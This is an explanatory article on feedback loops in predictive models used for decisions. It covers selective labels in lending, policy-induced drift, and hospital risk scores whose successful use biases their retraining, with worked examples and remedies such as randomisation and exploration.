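# Feedback loops in predictive models used for decisions, and how randomisation and online updating correct them

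## What is a feedback loop between a model and its data?

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown from known facts. For example, a bank might use an applicant's income and credit history to estimate whether they will repay a loan. Organisations build models from records of past cases, act on the predictions, and later rebuild the models from newer records. When the actions have affected the newer records, the model and its data form a feedback loop. A bank that uses a model to choose which loans to grant finds out about repayment only on those loans. Police who patrol where a model predicts crime record crime mostly in those places. A hospital gives extra care to patients with a high risk score, and some of them stay well because of it.

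The usual way to fix an out-of-date model is to refit it on fresh data, but in a feedback loop the old model has influenced those data. Researchers have two main remedies. One is to make some decisions at random, with known probabilities, so that the records also include people the model would have rejected. The other is to update the model continually, using an algorithm that makes some decisions to gather information.

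### From past cases to decisions

Training starts from pairs (x, y). The features x are what the lender knew about a past applicant, and the label y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label, and a training algorithm searches a family of candidate rules f for the one whose predictions ŷ = f(x) have the lowest average loss. With squared error, the loss for a prediction of 0.8 is 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. For a group of applicants with identical features, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the share of the group that repaid, so one can read the output as a probability of repayment.

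A decision policy is the rule that turns predictions into actions. The simplest policy, as Baumann (2025) explains in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, is to act only if the predicted probability reaches a threshold that is the same for everyone. In lending, the threshold depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose a lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender breaks even when 300p = 700(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7, so it approves anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 70%.

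Deployment means using the model on new applicants. The lender learns their outcomes months or years later, adds the new pairs to its records, and refits the model.

A low average loss on past cases indicates a low loss on future cases only if both come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of loan applicants and the same relation between their features and their repayment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard formulation of machine learning assumes the process behind the data is fixed, whatever the model predicts. This assumption is close to true for predictions of tomorrow's rain, but it fails for loans as soon as the lender acts on the first prediction.

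### What changes, and what causes the change

Researchers use the term "drift" for a change in the distribution of the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) divides drift into the usual two types. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), does not. The paper's example is a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Pictures taken in snow look different from its training data, but what counts as a car is the same. In the other type, P(Y|X) itself changes. In a recession, for example, people with the same income and credit history repay less often than before, so a model that used to predict their repayment accurately becomes wrong.

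A relation recorded in the data can change even if the underlying causes work as before. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the association between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment's effect stays the same.

Drift can also be classified by its cause. Outside drift has causes that would have operated without the model, such as the recession. Policy-induced drift results from decisions based on the model's predictions. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call these intrinsic and performative drift, and others call them exogenous and endogenous shift. Either kind can change P(X) or P(Y|X). Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*,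 give examples from hospitals. An ageing population causes outside drift. A triage model that alters which patients arrive, and when, changes P(X). A readmission model whose warnings prompt successful follow-up care changes P(Y|X), because patients with the same features now return less often.

How to respond to drift depends on its cause. If the cause is external, refitting on recent data is sensible because those data describe the conditions in which the model will be used. But if decisions based on the model caused the drift, refitting leads to new decisions, which can change the data again.

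The two can occur together, and Gower-Winter and colleagues note that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart. Their detector has to intervene in the system. It divides cases into blocks by the value of a feature, assigns predictions by block instead of taking them from the model, and swaps the assignments at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more or less common depending on the prediction it has been getting, the predictions are probably the cause. Because the method counts arriving cases, it would miss a loop in which the same people keep arriving and only their recorded outcomes change.

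### How decisions get into the data

Decisions alter data in three ways. The least visible is that they determine which outcomes are observed. An employer learns how well a candidate works only by hiring them, so rejected candidates have features on file but no label. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are available only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. The hiring decisions don't change the candidates themselves, but they make the labelled records an unrepresentative sample of them.

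Decisions can also change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some borrowers default who would otherwise have repaid it. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling. The readmission warning has the opposite effect, because the care it prompts prevents the readmission.

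The remaining way a model can affect its data is by changing people's characteristics, their behaviour, or how they appear in the records. An applicant who hears that the bank favours people with several credit lines may open a few more, which improves the application without improving the applicant's ability to repay.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide feedback loops into more specific types. They draw the path from person to features to prediction to decision as a chain of blocks, and name each loop after the block that the decision feeds back into. The five resulting types cover the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed. All five can occur at once in lending.

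| Loop in Pagan and colleagues | What the decision alters | In lending | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML model | The data set for refitting | Only approved applicants add a repayment record | Which outcomes are seen |
| Outcome | The outcome | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Outcomes changed |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan or a refusal changes someone's finances | People changed |
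| Feature | The recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the credit score | People changed |
| Sampling | Who turns up | Members of a group with many refusals stop applying | People changed |

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people react strategically. Applicants who open credit lines to look creditworthy create an adversarial feature loop. If a published rule instead led applicants to put their finances in order, they would create an adversarial individual loop, which the lender might welcome.

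An ML model loop does not form if every case enters the training data with its outcome, whatever the decision was. A changed outcome forms a loop only if someone later uses it, for instance to refit or check the model. Loops do not always do harm. In a recommender system that Pagan and colleagues simulated in 2023, the system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and a feature loop removed the error as later clicks corrected the record. But a sampling loop in the same study shrank one of two roughly equal groups from 504 to 89 of the 1,000 users, because users who got no recommendation left and newcomers resembled those who had stayed.

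### A lender with two bands

A simple hypothetical example of the selective-labels route is a lender whose applicants fall into two bands. The model gives everyone in a band the same prediction. Band A repays at 90%, and the model predicts 90%. Band B would repay at 75%, but the model predicts 60%, perhaps because its few early records of band B came from a bad year. The cause of the error doesn't affect what follows. The lender's threshold is the 70% break-even point described above.

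| | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Predicted repayment | 90% | 60% |
| True repayment, if approved | 90% | 75% |
| Decision | Approve all | Reject all |
| New repayment records | 10,000 | 0 |
| Average profit per loan, if granted | $200 | $50 |

The lender grants 10,000 loans, all in band A. Of these, 9,000 borrowers repay and 1,000 default. The next training set therefore holds 10,000 labelled cases from band A and none from band B. An analyst who now checks the model against the approved loans finds a predicted repayment rate of 90% and an observed rate of 90%. The match is perfect. (The analyst still cannot say which borrowers will default, only how many.)

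For half of the 20,000 applicants, however, the model's predicted repayment rate is 15 percentage points too low. The lender has refused 7,500 people who would have repaid, and it has passed up $500,000, since the 10,000 loans in band B would have brought in an average of $50 each. None of this appears in the lender's books, because refused applicants have no loans to repay or default on.

The same kinds of people apply as before, and they would repay at the same rates, so there has been no drift in the world. The policy has changed the induced distribution, which is the distribution of data that the lender observes while the policy is in use. That distribution contains no outcomes for band B, so refitting on those data cannot correct the 60% estimate.

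Pagan and colleagues' recommender had a similar gap in its data in the version with an ML model loop. It recorded interest only in items that it had recommended, and its predictions stayed poor for the less interested group long after they had become accurate for the other. They eventually improved because noise in the features occasionally pushed a few of that group's members over the threshold. Every applicant in the lender's band B gets exactly 60%, so none would cross the threshold by chance, and somebody would have to approve a few of them on purpose.

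### Older roots

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the activity it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts in the same year, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a forecast of 50% for a candidate would produce a vote of 56%, and a forecast of 70% would produce a vote of 66%. If the vote changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 50% and 70% will match the vote it produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that an algorithm can find valid forecasts efficiently, even where the response jumps, provided that the forecasts may be randomised. It also proved that such forecasts can be nearly worthless, because they can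 match outcomes on average but explain none of the variation between people.

In control engineering, Alexander Feldbaum addressed this problem in 1960 by introducing dual control, for machines whose behaviour is not fully known in advance. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), Feldbaum held that such a controller has to probe the system to learn about it, but also act cautiously to keep it stable. These aims conflict, and machine learning calls the same tension exploration against exploitation. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller, for one class of linear systems, that adds a random term to its action only while data are insufficient. In Rantzer's simulation, a single randomised step is enough for the controller to estimate the unknown parameters quickly. A lender that tried the same on band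 B would wait months or years for the results.

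## Why does retraining on approved cases preserve a lender's mistakes?

When the lender with two bands refits its model, it has no new records from band B, so it rejects the whole band again. This is an example of naive updating, which means refitting a model to data gathered while the previous model guided decisions, without correcting for that model's influence. Whether naive updating preserves mistakes depends on whom the lender approved, on what grounds, and what kind of model it fits.

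### The data that a policy induces

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never finds out whether that defendant would have come back for the hearing. Judges don't release people at random, so a model's accuracy on released defendants may differ from its accuracy on all defendants.

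Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, gave a formula for the distribution that a policy π induces. For a lender it is

P_π(X, Y) ∝ P(Y|X) · π(approve|X) · P(X)

P(X) is how common each kind of applicant is. π(approve|X) is the probability that the policy approves that kind of applicant, which is either 0 or 1 under a hard threshold. P(Y|X) is the rate at which that kind of applicant repays. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the overall approval rate makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, P(X) is ½ for each band, and the policy multiplies it by 1 for band A and by 0 for band B. Dividing by the approval rate of ½ then puts 100% of the induced distribution in band A.

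The policy's factor does not depend on Y, so among applicants of one kind it removes the same proportion of repayers and defaulters. The repayment rate in the records is therefore the true one, as long as there are any records. Suppose the lender had approved 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants in band B for reasons unrelated to repayment. Band B would then supply only 9% of the records, but about 750 of its 1,000 borrowers would repay, and refitting the model would move the estimate for the band to 75%.

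### When selection does harm

A lender can learn P(Y|X) from approved cases alone if it approves some applicants of every kind, its decisions use no relevant information beyond the recorded features, and its family of models contains the true relation. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) makes the same point about laboratory tests. A model trained only on tested patients can approach the true P(Y|X) as the data grow if the recorded features capture everything that affects both testing and illness.

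A hard approval threshold breaks the condition that some applicants of every kind are approved. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this condition is rarely reasonable under selective labels, where the decision determines whether the outcome is observed. The people deciding are trying to predict that same outcome, and the cases they find easiest to reject never produce a label. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to them.

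The effect of training only on selected cases depends on how many cases have almost no chance of selection. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers chose which reports to investigate, and only those reports had data on whether the child was placed outside the home. The workers confidently screened out only a small share of reports, and a model trained on the investigated ones also gave that share low risk scores. The researchers then made an artificial version of the data in which workers investigated far fewer reports and were always right to reject the others. A model trained on this version did not generalise to the rejected reports, and testing it on the investigated ones did not reveal the failure.

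Unrecorded information causes a different error. Suppose loan officers used to decide on a third band, C, in which 65% of the 10,000 applicants would repay. The officers interviewed everyone and approved the 2,000 who made the best impression, of whom 1,700 (85%) repaid. If nobody recorded the impressions, a model trained on those loans predicts 85% for the entire band. The lender then approves all 10,000 and loses an average of $50 on each. The model has estimated P(Y|X, approved), which equals P(Y|X) only when approval provides no information about repayment beyond X. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a method for such cases that compares a model with human judges by using differences in how many defendants the judges release.

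When a lender lets a model decide who gets a loan, approvals depend only on recorded features, so hidden information no longer affects which cases enter its future data. But the lender usually approves only applicants who score above a threshold, so it never learns whether those below it would have repaid.

The effect of selecting applicants by credit score depends on whether the model's form matches the true relation between score and repayment. If repayment follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the score, the part of the curve above the cut-off determines the part below it, and a logistic regression can in principle recover both. If the true relation has some other shape, the best-fitting curve depends on which scores are common in the data, so selection shifts the fit even when every score appears. An early classification of learning algorithms described some as insensitive to selection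 on features. Fan, Davidson and colleagues objected that the classification had not clearly separated the true relation from the model that the algorithm produces.

### Why further rounds do not help

Kilbertus and colleagues measure a policy by its expected profit per applicant, E[π(approve|X) · (P(repay|X) − c)], where c is the break-even repayment rate. With c = 0.7 and a unit of $1,000, the formula reproduces the expected profit of $200 a loan in band A (0.9 − 0.7) and $50 a loan in band B (0.75 − 0.7).

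Their Proposition 1 states that if the initial policy rejects a group of applicants who are worth approving, some model maximises profit on the observed data but earns less than the best policy on the whole population. The proof uses the fact that rejected applicants contribute nothing to observed profit. On the lender's 10,000 records, approving only band A makes $2 million, and so does approving both bands, because none of the records come from band B. Across all 20,000 applicants, approving only band A makes $2 million and approving both makes $2.5 million. The lender can't tell from its records which rule is better, so it could pick the better one only by luck.

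Proposition 2 limits the chance that repeated refitting will repair the damage. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if the new policy approves nobody whom the old one rejected. Suppose the initial policy rejects everyone the best policy would reject, and some other people too. If the update in round t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δ_t, then the lender's probability of reaching the best policy by round T is less than the sum of the δ's up to that round. If that sum is 0.1, the probability is below 10%. In the two-band example every δ is zero, because loans in band A have no effect on the estimate for band B.

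The bound is uninformative when updates often admit new people. Kilbertus and colleagues apply it to algorithms that change their decisions only in response to errors on the training set, and so stop changing once they classify every approved case correctly. Real loan books contain defaults, and a refit might well lower the cut-off a little. The effect of a refit depends on how the model extrapolates from approved to rejected applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues tested this with data on FICO scores, a widely used type of US credit score.

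Researchers simulated a new bank that knows each applicant's score, from 300 to 820, but not how often people with that score repay. The bank approves everyone above an initial cut-off, fits a logistic regression to their repayment records, and from then on approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. The researchers tried initial cut-offs from 500 to 800, each time sampling 10,000 scores from a population of 80% white and 20% Black applicants, and estimated each resulting policy's profit on a million simulated applicants. Lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions, but cut-offs of about 650 or more led to policies that were close to useless. A likely reason is that borrowers with high scores seldom default, so the regression has little evidence of how quickly repayment falls at lower scores. The harsh cut-offs produced equal approval rates for the two racial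 groups, so an audit of approval rates alone would have found nothing wrong.

Kilbertus and colleagues used a sample of 10,000 to show that the failure did not come from a shortage of data. More loans reduce random error only in the score bands where the bank lends. In band A, 10,000 loans give a repayment rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and ten times as many reduce it to 0.1. Band B still has no new records. If the model extrapolates, more loans above the cut-off make the fitted curve more precise there, but the curve may still be wrong for people below the cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that the bank has to give applicants at every score some chance of approval, which they call an exploring policy.

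### A counterexample with two kinds of applicant

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, constructed a case in which retraining on approved applicants lands as far from the right answer as the family of models allows. All applicants would repay. Each has a single feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to a limit B. It gives each applicant a score of θx and a predicted repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0, meaning a predicted probability of at least 50%.

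Suppose the lender could see everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and its average over the population is

0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this function is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1. Since the fraction is at least 0.5 for any θ in the allowed range, the slope is always positive and the best fit is θ = 0. The model then predicts 50% for everyone. This is a poor estimate, but the lender still makes the right decision by approving everyone.

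Now suppose the lender sees only approved cases and starts from some θ above 0, however small. Applicants with x = −1 get negative scores, so the lender rejects them. The records contain only applicants with x = 1, all of whom repaid. On these records the average loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so the first refit gives θ = B, and so does every later one.

If B is 5, for example, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the tenth of the population that it approves and 0.7% for the rest. Its average loss is 0.007 on the lender's records but about 4.5 on the population. Setting θ = 0 would have given a population loss of 0.69. The lender rejects nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The applicants do not change or react to the model.

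The example is deliberately extreme. The model has no intercept (a constant added to every score), so it cannot predict repayment for both kinds of applicant. Adding an intercept would not reliably fix this, because all the records have x = 1. Many combinations of intercept and slope fit those records equally well, and some would lead the lender to reject everyone with x = −1.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and credit scores that changed in response to the deployed model. One simulated lender retrained on the latest approved cases, and another used a method that also draws on data from earlier deployments. They performed almost identically. Older data adds little if the earlier models rejected the same people. A lender that made worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes ended closer than either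 of them to the model that complete data would have produced.

### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Lending to band C by mistake costs the lender $500,000 in one round, but it also produces 10,000 repayment records. From these, the lender estimates the band's repayment rate at 65%, below the break-even point, and stops lending to it. Rejecting band B by mistake costs $500,000 in forgone profit in the same round but produces no repayment records, so the lender keeps rejecting it. After five rounds, the mistake about band C has still cost $500,000, while the mistake about band B has cost $2.5 million.

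Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe wrong approvals as self-correcting, whereas a model that never sees the outcomes of rejected cases never corrects its wrong rejections. Correcting a wrong approval can be slow, because the lender may keep granting bad loans until the earlier ones default. A lender might begin by overestimating as many kinds of applicant as it underestimates. Retraining removes the overestimates that led to approvals but leaves the underestimates that led to rejections. Over time, the remaining errors become mostly wrong rejections, while the loan book appears to keep improving.

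Bad luck in the initial data can lead a lender to reject applicants wrongly, even without prejudice or a badly chosen model. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved this in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. In their theorem, the model has the correct form and starts from a random sample of labelled cases. One case in ten belongs to a group whose features do not overlap with anyone else's, so only the group's own records are informative about it. The group's true value is above the cut-off, but by no more than about one standard error of the initial estimate. The initial estimate therefore has a fixed chance of falling below the cut-off, after which the learner may never observe that group again. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

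Band B's true repayment rate is 5 points above the break-even rate of 70%. With 75 early records, the standard error of the estimate would also be 5 points, so the estimate would fall below break-even about 16% of the time. About one lender in six would therefore stop lending to band B, even after starting from a fair sample.

Even the best possible policy leaves some wrong rejections in place if the lender values profit now more than profit later. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses a single group of indistinguishable applicants whose repayment rate the lender does not know. The policy with the highest discounted profit is lenient at first, allowing approvals when the estimated repayment rate is somewhat below break-even, and becomes stricter as records accumulate. Once the estimate falls below the current limit, the lender stops approving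 applicants, so it collects no more repayment records and the estimate never changes, even if it is wrong. A lender that cared only about average profit over an unlimited future would always keep some chance of approval.

### Groups that lenders rejected in the past

US lenders once refused loans in neighbourhoods they considered undesirable, many of them predominantly Black, a practice known as redlining. The people they refused left no repayment records for a later model to learn from. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) call it "censoring" when a system never observes an outcome for people with certain features. Censoring may be harmless, as they point out, since those people might really have defaulted, but the lender cannot find out.

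In one simulation, the initial training data contained no members of a certain group who had repaid. The group made up 15% of the population, and its approval rate stayed at zero through every round of retraining. In another, the lender changed its approval threshold for the first round only, as it might in an economic downturn. Every later model rejected the group, although the overall approval rate was similar to that of a lender that had made no change. In a third, one of the group's features had different values in the initial data.

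Chien and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen repayer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison columns show results for a lender without the problem.

| Cause of the exclusion | AUC on the lender's records | Comparison | AUC on the whole population | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
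| Unrepresentative initial data | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| One-time change of threshold | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| Shifted feature in initial data | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

In all three simulations, the lender that excluded the group looked slightly more accurate on its own records but was considerably less accurate on the population. Recording errors can have the same effect as missing data. Chien and colleagues describe a group in which 70 of 100 people have the good outcome, but the records wrongly show a bad outcome for 40% of them. Only 42 good outcomes remain in the records, so a model that requires a good-outcome rate above 50% rejects the whole group.

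*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reviews evidence that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that such tests may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if people whom judges refused bail would not have reoffended.

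An auditor can still compare approval rates between groups, because this requires no outcomes. In the two-band example the rates are 100% and 0%, which shows that one group is excluded. To judge whether the exclusion is justified, the auditor would need to know how many creditworthy applicants each group contains. The auditor could fill this gap with the model's own predictions, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) cautions that predicted labels can amplify biases from the available data. Some medical data sets more crudely record every untested patient as healthy. Chang and Wiens note that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, and that a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women than for men.

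Competition between lenders does not necessarily solve the problem. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a mainstream bank and a subprime bank that charges higher interest. The mainstream bank's risk rules forbid lending to a group if the chance of a large loss exceeds a limit such as 1% or 5%. A majority group and a minority group both meet this limit, and loans to them have the same average return, but the bank overestimates how widely the minority group's returns vary. It therefore never lends to that group and never discovers its mistake. The subprime bank can lend to the group because its higher interest helps cover losses. The mainstream bank does not see the resulting repayment records, so the minority group goes on paying more for credit than the equally creditworthy majority.

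The model is theoretical, but it fits a 2016 US finding, cited by Bouyamourn and Tolbert, that Black and Hispanic borrowers were concentrated at high-risk lenders even when their credit records were good. In the model, a temporary subsidy or partial guarantee ends the trap by covering part of the mainstream bank's possible losses until the bank has made enough loans to correct its estimate. After that, the bank lends to the group without help.

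## Why does a risk score that prevents harm spoil its own update?

Unlike a lender, which never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, a hospital usually finds out what happened to its patients. But those outcomes depend on how doctors treated them. If a risk score leads doctors to treat the right people, fewer of those people come to harm, and a new score fitted to their records rates them as low-risk, so doctors who rely on it see no reason to treat them. The same can happen to a lender that phones the borrowers who seem most likely to miss a payment. If the calls work, the refitted model predicts that these borrowers will pay, and the lender stops calling.

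### Asthma and pneumonia

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, US researchers Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used hospital records to work out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. All eight did well. Among the roughly 30% of patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

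One method in the project produced readable rules, and one data set yielded the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Their risk would have been much higher without hospital care, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have chosen some of the patients who most needed that care.

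The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, for instance by removing asthma from the features, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

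Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 patients in Cooper's data, and asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. Experts can catch such patterns when they contradict medical knowledge, but they are less likely to notice when good treatment makes a dangerous condition look only somewhat less dangerous.

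All the patients in the data were inpatients, so the models estimated the risk of death under hospital care, but the decision depended on the risk at home. More records of the same kind would not have helped. The doctors' habits had shaped these records, and once a hospital acts on a score, the score shapes later records too.

### What the second score estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe what happens when a hospital replaces one risk score with another. Let Y be 1 if a patient has a bad outcome, such as an emergency admission, and 0 otherwise. The hospital fits the first score, ρ₀, before anyone has a score to act on, so ρ₀ estimates E[Y|X], the risk for patients with features X under existing care. Then it gives ρ₀ to doctors, who treat some patients differently because of it. The hospital fits the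 second score to the outcomes that follow, so the second score estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

The term do(ρ₀) means computing the first score and giving it to doctors. The second score therefore estimates patients' risk while doctors are using the first one. If the hospital replaces the first score with the second, that condition no longer holds.

Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission and the first score reflects this. Doctors take high-scoring patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. The hospital computed the scores in January, and its records for the year pair the January prescriptions with the admissions that followed, so the drug looks safer than it is.

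To follow the process over several updates, Liley and colleagues divide the facts about a patient into three sorts. Some are fixed, such as age (x_s). Others are in the score's data and open to change, such as current medication (x_a). The rest affect the risk but are missing from the data, such as blood pressure in some systems (X_l). A function f gives the risk for any combination of the three. Two further functions, g_a and g_l, describe how doctors change the patient's medication and blood pressure after seeing a score of ρ. For a patient with given recorded features, a perfectly fitted new score is then

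ρ(next) = h(ρ) = E[ f(x_s, g_a(ρ, x_a), g_l(ρ, X_l)) ]

where the average is over the unrecorded facts. The formula assumes that each update uses only the latest period's data, that the same kinds of patient arrive in every period, and that doctors respond to a given score in the same way each time. Nothing changes in the outside world, so any movement in the scores is policy-induced drift.

A higher score prompts more treatment, and treatment lowers the risk, so h slopes downwards. If h is also smooth, exactly one score satisfies h(ρ) = ρ. Retraining leaves this score, called a stable point, unchanged. Whether retraining reaches it depends on the slope of h. If a score is too high by a small amount d, the next score is off by about d times the slope. Each update therefore reverses the error, shrinking it to 40% of its previous size if the slope is −0.4 and enlarging it by 50% if the slope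 is −1.5.

Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope at the stable point is steeper than −1, the scores never converge unless they start exactly there, and end up alternating between two values. If the slope stays shallower than −1 by some fixed margin over the whole range of scores, they converge from any starting point. Convergence is guaranteed if a small change in the score changes the treatment only a little and a small change in the patient's condition changes the risk only a little, though scores can also converge without meeting both conditions. The theory of performative prediction gives convergence conditions for more general cases.

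### Scores that alternate and scores that settle

Take a group of patients with identical features, whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose first that doctors treat everyone with a score above 30%. The first score is 50%, so they treat the whole group, and 10% have the bad outcome. The refitted score is 10%, so in the next period they treat nobody, and 50% have the bad outcome. The refitted score is 50% again.

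Now suppose the response is graded, so doctors treat a share of the group equal to the score. With a score of 30%, they treat 30% of patients. The overall risk is 0.1ρ + 0.5(1 − ρ), so h(ρ) = 0.5 − 0.4ρ.

| Score | Treat everyone above 30% | Treat a share equal to the score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 10% | 30% |
| Third | 50% | 38% |
| Fourth | 10% | 34.8% |
| Fifth | 50% | 36.1% |
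| In the long run | Alternates between 50% and 10% | 35.7% |

With the threshold, no stable point exists, because any score above 30% leads to a next score of 10%, and any other score leads to 50%. (Liley and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because a hard threshold makes h jump.) Each score fits its training data perfectly but is wrong by 40 percentage points while in use. If 1,000 such patients arrive in each period, 100 have the bad outcome in one period and 500 in the next.

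Fitting each new score to all the data so far does not solve the problem in this example, although Liley and colleagues list the effects of pooling as an open question. After one untreated and one treated period, the pooled rate is 30%, which is not above the threshold, so the doctors treat nobody. That raises the pooled rate to 36.7%, so they then treat everybody. The score gradually approaches 30% and appears to be settling down, but the patients in every other period still go without treatment.

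The graded response does lead to a stable point, at 0.5/1.4, or 35.7%. This is the average risk in a group of which doctors treat 35.7%, so it lies between the treated and untreated risks. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 14 percentage points. The score is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that among patients with a given score, the share who have the bad outcome equals the score. Yet 64% of the patients miss a treatment that would have cut their risk by four-fifths.

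A settled score can also waste a limited budget. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, half the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and half have one of 73%. Retraining settles on scores of 23% and 63%, and 42.8% of patients then have the bad outcome. Spending the same budget entirely on the high-risk half would reduce that to 42.3%. The difference is small, but further retraining will not remove it, because the settled scores already match the outcomes that result from using them.

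### Better models that look worse

Hospitals often replace a score because they have a better method, but the feedback loop can hide the improvement. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first model that gave every patient a score of either 73% or 20%. They replaced it with a logistic regression that had the right form for the untreated risk. If nobody had acted on the scores, the switch would have cut the average error from 12 percentage points to 6. But doctors had acted on the crude scores, which changed the outcomes in the regression's training data, and the regression's average error was 20 points. A hospital that compared the two models' errors would have gone back to the crude model.

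Scotland's health service has had to replace a risk score in this way. General practitioners there can look up a score called SPARRA, which estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted the fourth version to records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors had access to the third version throughout those years. Wherever they used it to prevent an admission, the new score will tend to underestimate the risk of similar patients. The new version had a higher AUC than the old one (0.80 against 0.78), but the test patients came from the same years, so the comparison does not show how well the new version would perform once it replaced the old one.

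The same research suggests that a score may not need frequent updates. A model trained once, with a cut-off date in 2014, predicted admissions about equally well at every later date tested, up to May 2017. The health service used the third version for about ten years without refitting it. Leaving a model alone avoids the recursion, but the model then won't reflect any change in the outside world.

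If a hospital wants to refit its risk score, Liley and colleagues suggest recording patients' features again after treatment, fixing in advance how doctors respond to each score, or keeping a holdout set of randomly chosen patients for whom nobody computes the score.

### Retraining in simulated hospitals

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes simulations of models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After one round of retraining, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the bad outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

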